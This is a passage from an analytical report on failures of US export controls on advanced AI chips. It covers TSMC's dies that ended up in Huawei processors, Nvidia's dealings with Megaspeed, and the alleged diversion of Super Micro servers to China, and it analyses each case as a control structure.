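TSMC says it could not have known. In its annual report, published in April 2025, it wrote that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" of who uses its chips (Bloomberg Law, *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips*, 2025). This has some merit, because TSMC's chips very often end up in other companies' products for legitimate reasons (Taipei Times, 2025). Qualcomm and MediaTek, for example, have TSMC make mobile chips that go into Xiaomi's phones, and a foundry that treated every such arrangement as suspicious would lose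 most of its customers.

The explanation is weaker for the chip itself. TSMC needed the layout of the Sophgo die to manufacture it. If its staff could recognise in October 2024 that an order resembled an Ascend processor, they might have been able to do so a year earlier, unless the designs differed in ways that have not been published. It seems more likely that nobody was responsible for checking than that TSMC ignored a resemblance for money, since the orders were worth about half a per cent of its 2024 revenue of some $90 billion.

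The feedback that corrected TSMC's belief came from TechInsights, a company outside the control structure that sells its analyses to subscribers. TechInsights has no duty to enforce export rules, and it could examine the processor only after Huawei had built and sold it. An analyst can add such a company to the diagram as a source of feedback if the diagram also records how late the feedback comes.

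The government's response to TSMC has been even slower. In April 2025 two unnamed people told Reuters that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, about twice the value of the wafers. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a similar multiple, $252.5 million, for sending about $126 million of equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest foundry, without the required licences. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that Applied's internal messages showed concern that SMIC would turn to competitors if the equipment was late. Seagate paid proportionally less in 2023, $300 million over hard drives worth more than $1.1 billion.

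No penalty for TSMC had become public by August 2026. In a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), its Republican chair, John Moolenaar, credited the Commerce Department with "holding TSMC accountable". But he cited only the Reuters report of a possible fine, and in August 2026 he still called the penalty "potential". Almost two years after the discovery, other foundries had little evidence of what penalty a similar mistake would bring.

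### A presumption in place of a customer's word

Before 2025, a company could lie to a foundry about what a chip could do and who would use it. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, made such lies less useful. Foundries and packagers that export a chip made on the 16/14-nanometre generation or a newer one must now presume that it is a restricted chip designed for data centres. Unless that presumption is overcome, the chip needs a licence for export to any country.

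The main way to overcome it runs through the designer. BIS clears some companies individually as *approved* designers. Others are *authorized* because they meet general conditions, including where they have their headquarters. A designer with either status can attest that its chip falls below the threshold for restricted chips. Under the original rule certain foundries and packagers could also attest to the characteristics of the finished chip, such as a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. (An H100 has 80 billion.)

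This change is a sensible fix to the process model. Foundries used to assume an order was harmless if they had no information about the customer, and now they must assume it is not. They no longer need to detect lies by customers such as Sophgo, because a Chinese designer without approval cannot obtain an advanced chip simply by describing it as something else.

The rule's legal basis was less secure. It relied on a worldwide licence requirement first introduced in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear whether foundries still needed licences. Moolenaar wrote that, as far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to follow the foundry rule, but he feared that some company would decide licences were no longer required. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised the same gap in a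 July 2026 letter to BIS, which is on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House hearing that month that there was no loophole, because supplying advanced AI chips to a front company for a restricted country's firm already broke the rules (聯合新聞網, *美商務部次長：為中國空殼公司生產晶片違反規定*). He may have been right about the law, but that didn't answer the practical worry. TSMC was already forbidden to supply Huawei in 2023, but it lacked a way to find out that it was doing so.

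BIS settled the question with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule is best known for its provisions on data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies, but it also affects foundries and packagers. It formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and created a separate licence requirement for restricted advanced chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorized.

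It also removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption for designers from certain countries. National Law Review (2026) lists these as the countries in three of BIS's groups of concern, which include China, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In most such cases, a statement from the foundry or packager about the finished chip is no longer enough, and the designer itself must be approved or authorized. The test applies to both the designer's own location and the headquarters of its ultimate parent, so a Chinese company's design subsidiary in Singapore fails on both counts.

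The rule burdens many designers who have nothing to do with Huawei. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers with headquarters outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries cannot become authorized. These include Israeli designers, who face immediate disruption unless they already have individual approval. The 16/14-nanometre generation is about ten years old, and manufacturers also use it for phones, televisions and cars. Three days after the rule took effect, Tom's Hardware relayed a report by Nikkei Asia that TSMC was holding several shipments for review, some of them for designers outside China. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) notes that TSMC had not confirmed this. If the report is true, TSMC can act within days when its instructions are clear, far faster than ASML could, though holding shipments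 only affects chips that have not yet left.

The rule moves much of the remaining risk to BIS. When a foundry checks whether a designer is approved, it relies on the agency's process model, so a front company that obtained approval would pass every later check. BIS staff have to examine each application well enough to prevent that, but Kessler told the July hearing that they were overloaded and that he needed many more enforcement officers. The foundry still has to investigate who owns the customer, because a designer with a hidden Chinese parent looks eligible. TSMC acts as a controller when it does this, and as BIS's actuator when it looks up a name on the list.

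TSMC also answers to Taiwan's government, which does not currently treat the unauthorised export of AI chips to China as a crime. According to Asianet Newsable's *Amid TSMC-Terafab Talks, Taiwan Said To Be Mulling Greater Curbs*, the economy minister said in October 2026 that Taiwan would add advanced chips and AI servers to its list of controlled goods, which would make such exports a crime, but he gave no date. Taiwan's government is moving towards the American position, unlike the Dutch government in ASML's case.

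### Whether the controls speed up Chinese substitutes

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that restrictions defeat their own purpose. Keeping immersion machines out of China, he said in October 2026, "might slow down China, but it's not going to stop" it from building its own. Chinese chipmakers have little reason to put up with an inferior local machine while they can buy from ASML. Once they cannot, they have to buy from the local manufacturer, which gives it the money and practical experience it needs to improve. Critics of the MATCH Act add that if ASML stopped maintaining its machines, Chinese engineers could take them apart and copy them.

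Dassen has an interest in the matter, since IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk, but some evidence supports his argument. In July 2026 The Information reported that an unnamed Chinese company had begun to manufacture an immersion DUV machine, though analysts doubt that China can quickly produce many. The Chinese government has also told its chipmakers to use domestic tools for half of their new capacity, according to a January 2026 article reposted by SoylentNews. The same article mentions reports of a secret effort to reverse-engineer EUV and of an improvised "Frankenstein" EUV machine that had yet to produce a chip and was still far from continuous use in a factory.

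Moolenaar replies that China would do all this anyway. He told a Dutch newspaper that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build up its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. If he is right, continued sales would give ASML some years of revenue and China more chips in the meantime, but would not make China any less determined to replace ASML. The disagreement is therefore over how much the controls speed up China's efforts. The new DUV machine and the order to buy domestic tools don't settle this, because both are also consistent with a policy of self-sufficiency that China would have followed without the controls.

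Published estimates of Huawei's chip production are far apart, which makes it hard to tell whether the controls are working for now. In 2025 the Commerce Department projected that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips domestically that year. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) compares this with the roughly 14 million AI chips that American companies were deploying. By December, officials in the same administration were citing an estimate that Huawei's capacity for the 910C alone would rise to "a few million" in 2026. The two Huawei figures are forecasts for different years, not counts of finished chips.

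The low number was used to argue that export controls were working, and the high one figured in the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell a better chip to China. Moolenaar thought it far from clear that China could make the 910C at scale, because the chip's main parts had come from TSMC in Taiwan and from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. He cited a report that SMIC had so little advanced capacity that the government was rationing it in Huawei's favour. More factories may relieve the shortage. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, reports that another foundry, Hua Hong, was in line to take over some of SMIC's work for Huawei, and that the Commerce Department had begun to restrict Hua Hong's supply of American tools.

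The Sophgo case offers some firmer evidence that the controls work. At the Commerce Department's production rate for 2025, Huawei would have needed more than seven years to make as many 910Cs domestically as it could make with three million TSMC dies. With a good domestic source, Huawei would have had little reason to get its most important component through an intermediary and risk losing that supply once someone took a chip apart. Huawei's recent output is also a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do, because some of the processors it sold as its own contained silicon from Taiwan. Until that stock runs out, counting Ascend chips will overstate how far China has replaced TSMC.

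## Nvidia and Megaspeed: a seller that must police its own customer

TSMC was no longer taking Huawei's orders when TSMC's dies turned up in a Huawei processor. Nvidia, by contrast, knew the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed well. It admitted Megaspeed to its partner programme in 2023, and Nvidia staff visited sites where Megaspeed kept its servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list in June 2025, about 17 months before the US Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List.

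American authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed says it conducts lawful business and complies with the export rules. By early December 2026, no court or agency had found that it diverted chips. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that the blacklisting is a trade measure and not proof of a crime.

### A partner with little cash

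Megaspeed was formerly 7Road International, which Tom's Hardware describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that Alice Huang, who is not related to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a controlling stake in 2023. Megaspeed joined Nvidia's cloud partner programme that year and gained priority access to new chips. GZERO Media reports that Megaspeed named the Chinese technology company Alibaba as one of its "anchor partners".

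Megaspeed soon became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that traces smuggling through public data, puts Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 at $4.6 billion. The Office of Senator Tom Cotton calculates that Megaspeed's purchases made up nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales in a single year. Reuters found $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's internal contract approvals for 2024 and 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. Those approvals also cover deposits, loans and data-centre agreements, so the total is not directly comparable with C4ADS's import figure.

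According to Thairath, Megaspeed had little cash and did not explain how it paid for all this. At least some of the funding came from Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex, lent Megaspeed money in 2024 and took the whole business of Megaspeed's Malaysian arm as collateral, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Apex also paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

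An Nvidia employee who asked where the money came from would therefore have found a Chinese customer. That would not by itself have shown a violation, because Chinese companies could often lawfully rent chips in Malaysia at the time. But a server that will stay in Malaysia and compute for Alibaba over a network looks the same on delivery as one that will go on to China, so Nvidia had to go back later and check whether the server was still there.

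### The unopened boxes

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they use the machines and to accept in-person inspections. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that data centres often keep new servers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. At Megaspeed, he said, Nvidia at some point "got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he testified that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sell list.

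Sealed boxes are poor feedback, because they may hold servers waiting for a building to get its power supply, or no servers at all. American officials also came across boxed chips at a Malaysian data centre, according to Cotton's office. Nvidia learned more from Megaspeed's reluctance than from the boxes, and if Huang's account is right, it drew a sensible conclusion from that reluctance.

Accounts differ on why the sales ended. In May 2025, the month before the no-sell decision, investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, according to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments reported in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. Cotton's office says Megaspeed stopped ordering once Malaysia and Singapore began to crack down on smuggling. heise online's *MSI*, drawing on the New York Times, reports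 that Nvidia had further shipments ready when Megaspeed unexpectedly stopped paying.

These accounts can all be partly true, but Nvidia deserves a different amount of credit under each. If the boxes persuaded Teter, Nvidia's own feedback worked. If the request for records persuaded him, the government prompted the decision. If Megaspeed had already stopped buying, the no-sell list prevented few sales. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Huang also said he had learned the details of Teter's decision only that week, so his testimony is not enough to choose between the accounts.

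After Nvidia's decision, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, the police took her passport, but Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her, and it let her leave.

### Deliveries after the block

Nvidia says it cut off all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. The New York Times found shipping records for more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips that went to Megaspeed over roughly the next eight months. Bloomberg found Malaysian records of at least 17,544 Nvidia GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, arriving in November 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026). If the two outlets counted the same goods, nearly all of them arrived that month.

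Nvidia's statement and the records can both be true if another company made the deliveries. Megaspeed reportedly bought many of its chips from Aivres, an American subsidiary of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur. At the time, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could generally buy advanced chips without a licence, and a server maker that Nvidia had not warned would have taken Megaspeed for an ordinary customer. In that case, Nvidia's decision was right but had no effect.

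The remedy depends on who filled the orders. If Nvidia's own staff filled orders from a company on the list, the order system should have blocked those orders. If server makers filled them, Nvidia needed to pass the decision on to those server makers. Nvidia can do this. In November 2026, according to GZERO Media, it told the companies that build servers around its chips to stop deliveries to four Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore and Malaysia. A new federal rule backed that instruction, but server makers depend on Nvidia for chips and would probably have obeyed a request about one customer in 2025 even without such a rule.

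### Seventeen months

Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies, including Apex, to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. They now need a licence for anything covered by the American export rules, and officials will review applications under a "presumption of denial", according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba says that Apex never diverted restricted chips and that its listing is a mistake.

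Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 511 to 540 days before Commerce acted. Commerce took between 23 and 35 months to act after opening its own investigation in 2024. Nvidia did not act quickly either, as Huang testified that he learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024", at least five months before Nvidia stopped sales.

The listing procedure does not explain the government's delay. A committee of several agencies adds companies by majority vote, and it listed Sophgo and its affiliates in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), about three months after TechInsights found the TSMC die in Huawei's processor. The evidence was clearer in that case, since TechInsights had the chip itself, while the Megaspeed investigators were trying to find out whether machines were missing. A wish to avoid alerting Megaspeed is an unlikely reason for the delay, because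 Alice Huang had known about the investigation since officials questioned her in 2025. Part of the delay may be unrelated to Megaspeed, because Commerce had listed no companies since October 2025.

Nvidia's dealings with the regulator may also have affected the case. In August 2025 Teter emailed the Commerce agents building the Megaspeed case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The Justice Department took over the investigation soon afterwards, and the Wall Street Journal reported that some officials there feared the contact had tainted it. Nvidia says it wanted to provide information and help stop illegal shipments. Commerce says that Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia and that BIS follows the rules in its enforcement work. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the case.

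Bloomberg, as relayed by Freedom Bunker, alleges more specifically that Nvidia told the government about roughly 50,000 fewer chips than it sold to Megaspeed. If so, Commerce had a badly wrong process model because it relied on the seller for its feedback. It could also have consulted trade records, where journalists and C4ADS found much of what they know about Megaspeed. Chipmakers could consult these records too.

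The listing added little when it came, because a rule that took effect four days earlier already required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The main change was that officials would now expect to refuse those licences. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that the listing would barely affect chips made in Taiwan, because Commerce had left out a provision on foreign-made products. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

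### What Nvidia says it can see

Huang conceded to the senators that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said the problem arose "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". In his opening statement, published in CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee tomorrow*, he said no company could stop smuggling alone.

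This is a fair account of how Nvidia sells, since it often has a contract only with the first of several buyers, but it fits Megaspeed poorly. Even when Megaspeed bought through a server maker, it was in Nvidia's partner programme, and Nvidia had sent people to look at its machines. Nvidia already knew about Megaspeed, though it could lose track of a server after Megaspeed resold it.

Huang also said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. These statements concern Nvidia's process model. A seller that receives little feedback can make them honestly, and more easily the less it investigates. To account for this, American export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, and lets the authorities infer that awareness from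 a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. Several lawmakers accused Huang of such avoidance. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas, but an unnamed person told NPR that Nvidia is cooperating and that investigators do not regard it as a target, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

Nvidia's public position on Megaspeed did not change after June 2025, whatever Teter had concluded about the company that month. When the New York Times reported on Megaspeed that autumn, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had any ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. In November Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth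 Warren accusing Huang of lying about smuggling and about having counted every one of Megaspeed's chips. Huang answered that his statements had been truthful, but said he could not recall when he learned that Megaspeed was on the no-sell list. If he did not know by November, Nvidia's chief executive had gone five months without learning of the company's most important doubt about one of its largest customers.

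It is also unclear who was supposed to act on such doubts. House members said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter told them the next day he was not in charge of it. Two of Nvidia's most senior people apparently disagreed about who was responsible. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in the documents that AI developers publish, which describe some control actions without naming who is responsible for them.

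### Salespeople as inspectors

Nvidia has a legal duty not to supply forbidden users and a commercial goal of selling more chips, and it often gave both jobs to the same people. Local salespeople at Nvidia and at the server maker Super Micro frequently did the inspections and collected the buyers' certificates, according to GZERO Media. A salesperson who reports a missing server may lose a customer who accounts for a good part of the year's sales. Even without dishonesty, the checks are weakened if the salesperson accepts a plausible explanation and doesn't come back the following week.

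The New York Times counted about three dozen people on Nvidia's global trade compliance team, out of 42,000 employees. It also estimates that Nvidia has spent more on lobbying in Washington since 2022 than on expanding that team. Headcount is a crude measure of care, but a team that small cannot inspect many data centres on several continents in person, which may be why the work fell to salespeople. Jensen Huang had his own conflict of interest, because he had a relationship with Alice Huang that he did not report to Nvidia's board.

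Nvidia seems to have run its partner programme with similar priorities. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that RiCloud AI, a San Jose data-centre company with a Chinese parent, was one of Nvidia's preferred partners. Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud as American, and they may be legal. But the example suggests that membership in the programme is weak evidence that Nvidia has looked into who owns a buyer.

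### New officers and a new committee

On 30 November 2026, three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced changes to its export controls. It created the post of chief compliance officer, reporting to Huang and the board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. A new vice president of global intelligence will assess national security risks, and the chief security officer will report directly to Huang. The board has set up a committee on national security and export control. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery and to require some overseas cloud providers to use software that reports where their chips are.

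The compliance officer's post is the most useful of these changes. Someone now clearly holds the job that Huang and Teter each seemed to think belonged elsewhere, and can go to the board when the chief executive has a personal or commercial interest in a customer. The intelligence post could supply information that salespeople are badly placed to collect, such as who really owns a buyer and who is lending it money. Reporting directly to Huang will help if he didn't hear about Megaspeed, but much less if he heard and preferred not to act.

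The committee depends on directors who are willing to overrule Huang, and recent events give little assurance that they are. He resigned on 12 November. Later that month, the chair said the board did not intend to bring him back, but within days the board voted unanimously to do so, after President Trump had called into its meeting.

In his opening statement, Huang did not say how many people the compliance team would have, whether it could hold an order despite the sales department's objections, or whether salespeople would keep inspecting their own customers. Taking inspections away from salespeople would probably do more than another senior appointment, since a compliance officer can act only on what the inspectors report.

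### Nvidia's defence

Nvidia's case is stronger than the hearing suggested. Nvidia says its policy is to strictly follow the Commerce and Treasury departments' lists, and Commerce did not blacklist Megaspeed until 23 November 2026. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop* explains that companies in Singapore could buy advanced chips for their data centres without a licence until that month. If Nvidia did stop selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, it gave up a very large customer that the government still allowed others to supply.

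Ownership is the exception, because the rules already restricted sales to foreign companies with headquarters in China. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that American investigators are asking whether Megaspeed, which is registered in Singapore, was Chinese in practice. If it was, some sales may have been illegal even if every server stayed in Malaysia.

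Nvidia's supporters also say it cannot keep track of everything it has sold. Sellers of most goods have no general duty to track them through later sales. Nvidia also lacks the police powers of Singapore's officers, who inspected the premises and questioned the person in charge but could not find enough evidence to bring a charge.

Megaspeed's growth was not suspicious in itself. Demand for data centres in the region was booming, and much of it came from China. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 per cent of the capacity in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre hub, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. A legitimate cloud company with Alibaba as its main customer would also have grown very fast and paid for its servers with Alibaba's money.

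Evidence published since then still leaves some doubt. Epoch AI, a research group, infers from Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed's Malaysian data centres hold tens of thousands fewer chips than the company imported. But Megaspeed also had projects in Thailand and Indonesia, so the missing chips are not necessarily in China. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues traced nearly 400 servers, 28 of them with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips, to three Chinese companies with ties to Huang and her family. This is serious evidence that controlled chips reached China, but these ties do not establish that Megaspeed supplied them.

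The defence works well against the claim that Nvidia should have recognised a smuggler in 2023. It is weaker for the period after Huang learned of the investigations, when there was more to explain than growth. Nvidia also cannot use every part of the defence at once. A company that only follows government lists is the government's actuator, but no list required Nvidia to drop Megaspeed. Teter made that decision, so Nvidia is a controller, and it is reasonable to ask whether he should have made it sooner.

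### The unsafe control actions

A control action can be unsafe even when no diversion follows, so the table below does not assume that Megaspeed diverted any chips.

| How the control action is unsafe | The action | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | Nvidia does not hold a partner's orders while the authorities investigate the partner for diversion | Admitted in part: Huang knew of investigations in 2024, and Nvidia says it cut off sales in June 2025 |
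| It is wrong in the circumstances | Nvidia gives priority access to a buyer without establishing who controls it | Alleged: investigators are still examining Megaspeed's ownership |
| It comes too late | Commerce blacklists a buyer 17 months after the main chip seller has barred it, while other companies can still supply it | Official dates; journalists found the later deliveries in trade records |
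| It stops too soon | Nvidia's inspectors leave before they have seen inside all the boxes | Huang's testimony that Megaspeed did not want them to look |

The last of these is the hardest for Nvidia to correct by itself, because it has no legal power to open a customer's boxes. It can refuse the next order or withdraw technical support, but a buyer that already has all the chips it needs has little to lose by turning the inspectors away. Nvidia therefore has the most leverage before it ships the bulk of an order, and could require a full count of each delivery before sending the next.

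## Super Micro's servers: when the feedback is faked

Counting boxes helps a seller only if they contain the labeled products. In August 2025 the server maker Super Micro audited a warehouse where a Southeast Asian customer was supposedly storing the servers it had bought. US prosecutors say that the servers had already gone to China and that smugglers had put non-working replicas in their place.

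### The charges

A federal court in New York unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026, two days after prosecutors filed it, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It charges three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Prosecutors did not name the manufacturer, but *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) confirmed the same day that the three had ties to the company and said it was not a defendant.

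The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest official summary, alleges that Liaw and Chang directed executives at the customer, "Company-1", to order servers as if for Company-1's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The department also alleges that the defendants and Company-1's executives produced false records naming Company-1 as the end user to get the orders approved inside Super Micro.

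The smugglers reused some of the dummies when the Commerce Department arranged its own inspection after Super Micro's audit. Sun and another broker prepared by moving labels and serial-number stickers onto dummies and packing them in Super Micro's boxes, and surveillance cameras filmed them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* dates this to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, Sun made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

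Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro, according to Rubenfeld's (2026) *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*. Chang remains a fugitive, and no jury has yet heard the case against him or Liaw.

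Super Micro has cut ties with all three men. Singapore is investigating too, and its home affairs ministry complained on 13 November that the company had given only limited cooperation. Super Micro replied that it had been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### $2.5 billion and $510 million

Company-1 spent about $2.5 billion on Super Micro's servers in 2024 and 2025. According to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Jacobs, in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*, treats the larger sum as the value of the smuggled goods, as did much of the press. In its summary, the Justice Department claims only that "massive quantities" of what Company-1 bought went to China. The true value could therefore be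 anything from about a fifth of the purchases to all of them.

An earlier case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, involved simpler lies. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu bought the chips from a supplier in North Carolina and lied about them on shipping documents. His company had almost no assets and received more than $50 million from companies and people with ties to China. A supplier might have caught this without a site visit by asking how such a small company could afford such a large order.

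### An inspection that the buyer can stage

Super Micro's compliance team was a controller responsible for preventing diversion. In its process model, the servers were in Company-1's warehouse, and the audit was its feedback. But Company-1 rented the building, and the smugglers chose what the auditors would find there without having to bring back any of the servers.

A little arithmetic shows how much such an audit is worth. Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that the servers are in the warehouse and that they have gone, and that an honest buyer always passes. If a dishonest buyer can stage a pass nine times out of ten, then after a pass the probability that the servers are really there is

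0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 53 per cent

The team has learned almost nothing from the audit. With a test that dummies would pass only one time in twenty, the same calculation gives 95 per cent. A team that treats the weaker audit as proof is worse off than one that never inspected, because it will approve later orders with more confidence. A second inspection of the same kind adds little, since dummies that fool one set of inspectors will probably fool the next.

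If the charges are true, Super Micro also had an adversary inside the company. A control-structure model that shows the company as one box would hide this. The compliance team and the sales executives need separate boxes, because Liaw had a commercial reason to get the orders approved and probably outranked the people checking them.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) use the case to suggest better inspections. Inspectors should get the names and credentials of the buyer's representatives in advance and check them at the door, since one of the defendants had posed as an assistant from a local law firm. They should also look for moved stickers and make sure the equipment works. The best test is to switch on a machine and verify its chip's identity using a secret key stored inside the chip, because a replica would fail this test even if it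 had the right sticker.

### Comparing purchases with electricity

An analyst can also check a buyer without visiting the warehouse. Servers are useful only in a building with enough electricity to run them, so the analyst can estimate how much power the buyer's purchases need and compare this with the power it has.

The estimate needs assumptions about price, power and overheads. A reasonable price range for a server with eight Nvidia chips is $300,000 to $500,000, since the Malaysian import records in the Megaspeed case value newer GB300 processors at about $45,000 each, or $360,000 for eight. Nvidia's own eight-chip servers use at most 10.2 kilowatts with H100s and about 14.3 with B200s, according to its specifications, and the indictment mentions both chips. Cooling and other overheads might add 30 per cent to the power use in a hot climate, which is a guess for a fairly efficient building.

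| | If all were H100 servers | If all were B200 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed price per server | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Servers bought with $2.5 billion | 8,300 | 5,000 |
| Maximum power per server | 10.2 kW | 14.3 kW |
| Power for the servers | 85 MW | 72 MW |
| Power with cooling and overheads | 110 MW | 93 MW |

The mix of servers doesn't change the result much, because the more expensive ones use more power. Company-1 needed roughly 90 to 110 megawatts to run everything it bought. That is more than the 68.4 megawatts a Malaysian landlord got back when it ended its contract with Megaspeed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

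Prosecutors did not name Company-1 when they announced the charges, so outsiders do not know its data-centre capacity and cannot finish the comparison. Super Micro knew the buyer and could have finished it by asking for Company-1's leases and electricity contracts. If Company-1 had shown 20 megawatts of capacity, for example, that would have been enough to run only about a fifth of its servers, and the compliance team would have had to ask why it kept ordering more.

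This check can reveal a gap of 50 per cent but not one of 5 per cent. A gap may also have an innocent explanation, such as a delayed building or a lawful resale. A dishonest buyer could forge a lease, so the seller should confirm the figures with the landlord or the electricity company. The buyer would then also need an accomplice there, which is harder to arrange than a warehouse full of replica servers.

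### How many chips smugglers move

At the same prices, Company-1's purchases would have contained roughly 40,000 to 67,000 chips, and the $510 million of servers roughly 8,000 to 14,000. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers" going to Chinese customers, which fits the low end of the second range better.

Court cases give a lower limit for the whole trade. Tom's Hardware also reports that a technology executive was arrested in California, accused of smuggling $300 million of Nvidia servers. Together with the $510 million and Hsu's $160 million, that makes nearly $1 billion, or about 15,000 to 26,000 chips. The total includes some of Hsu's chips that the authorities seized or stopped before they arrived, and some of the rest is still only alleged.

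Estimates of total smuggling, including undetected cases, are much less certain. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the Super Micro charges are true, one group moved about as many chips in three weeks of 2025 as the low end of that range for all of 2024. That makes the low end look doubtful, though the figures cover different years.

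Trade records show only a small part of the smuggling. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS searched shipments from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million worth of several types of Nvidia chips on regional smuggling routes, barely enough to buy 50 servers. A search for Nvidia chips misses shipments that smugglers mislabel on customs forms. Officials will also find it hard to tell from arrests whether a new rule has reduced smuggling, because more arrests could mean either more smuggling or better policing.

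### What to check, and who can do it

Avellar and Grunewald describe ten checks that they think could be working within about a year. They group the checks by whether they verify where the chips are, who has them or what they are used for. The table covers nine of the ten, with the two kinds of video inspection in one row. The remaining check, an audit of how much compute a cloud provides to its customers, matters mainly for rented chips.

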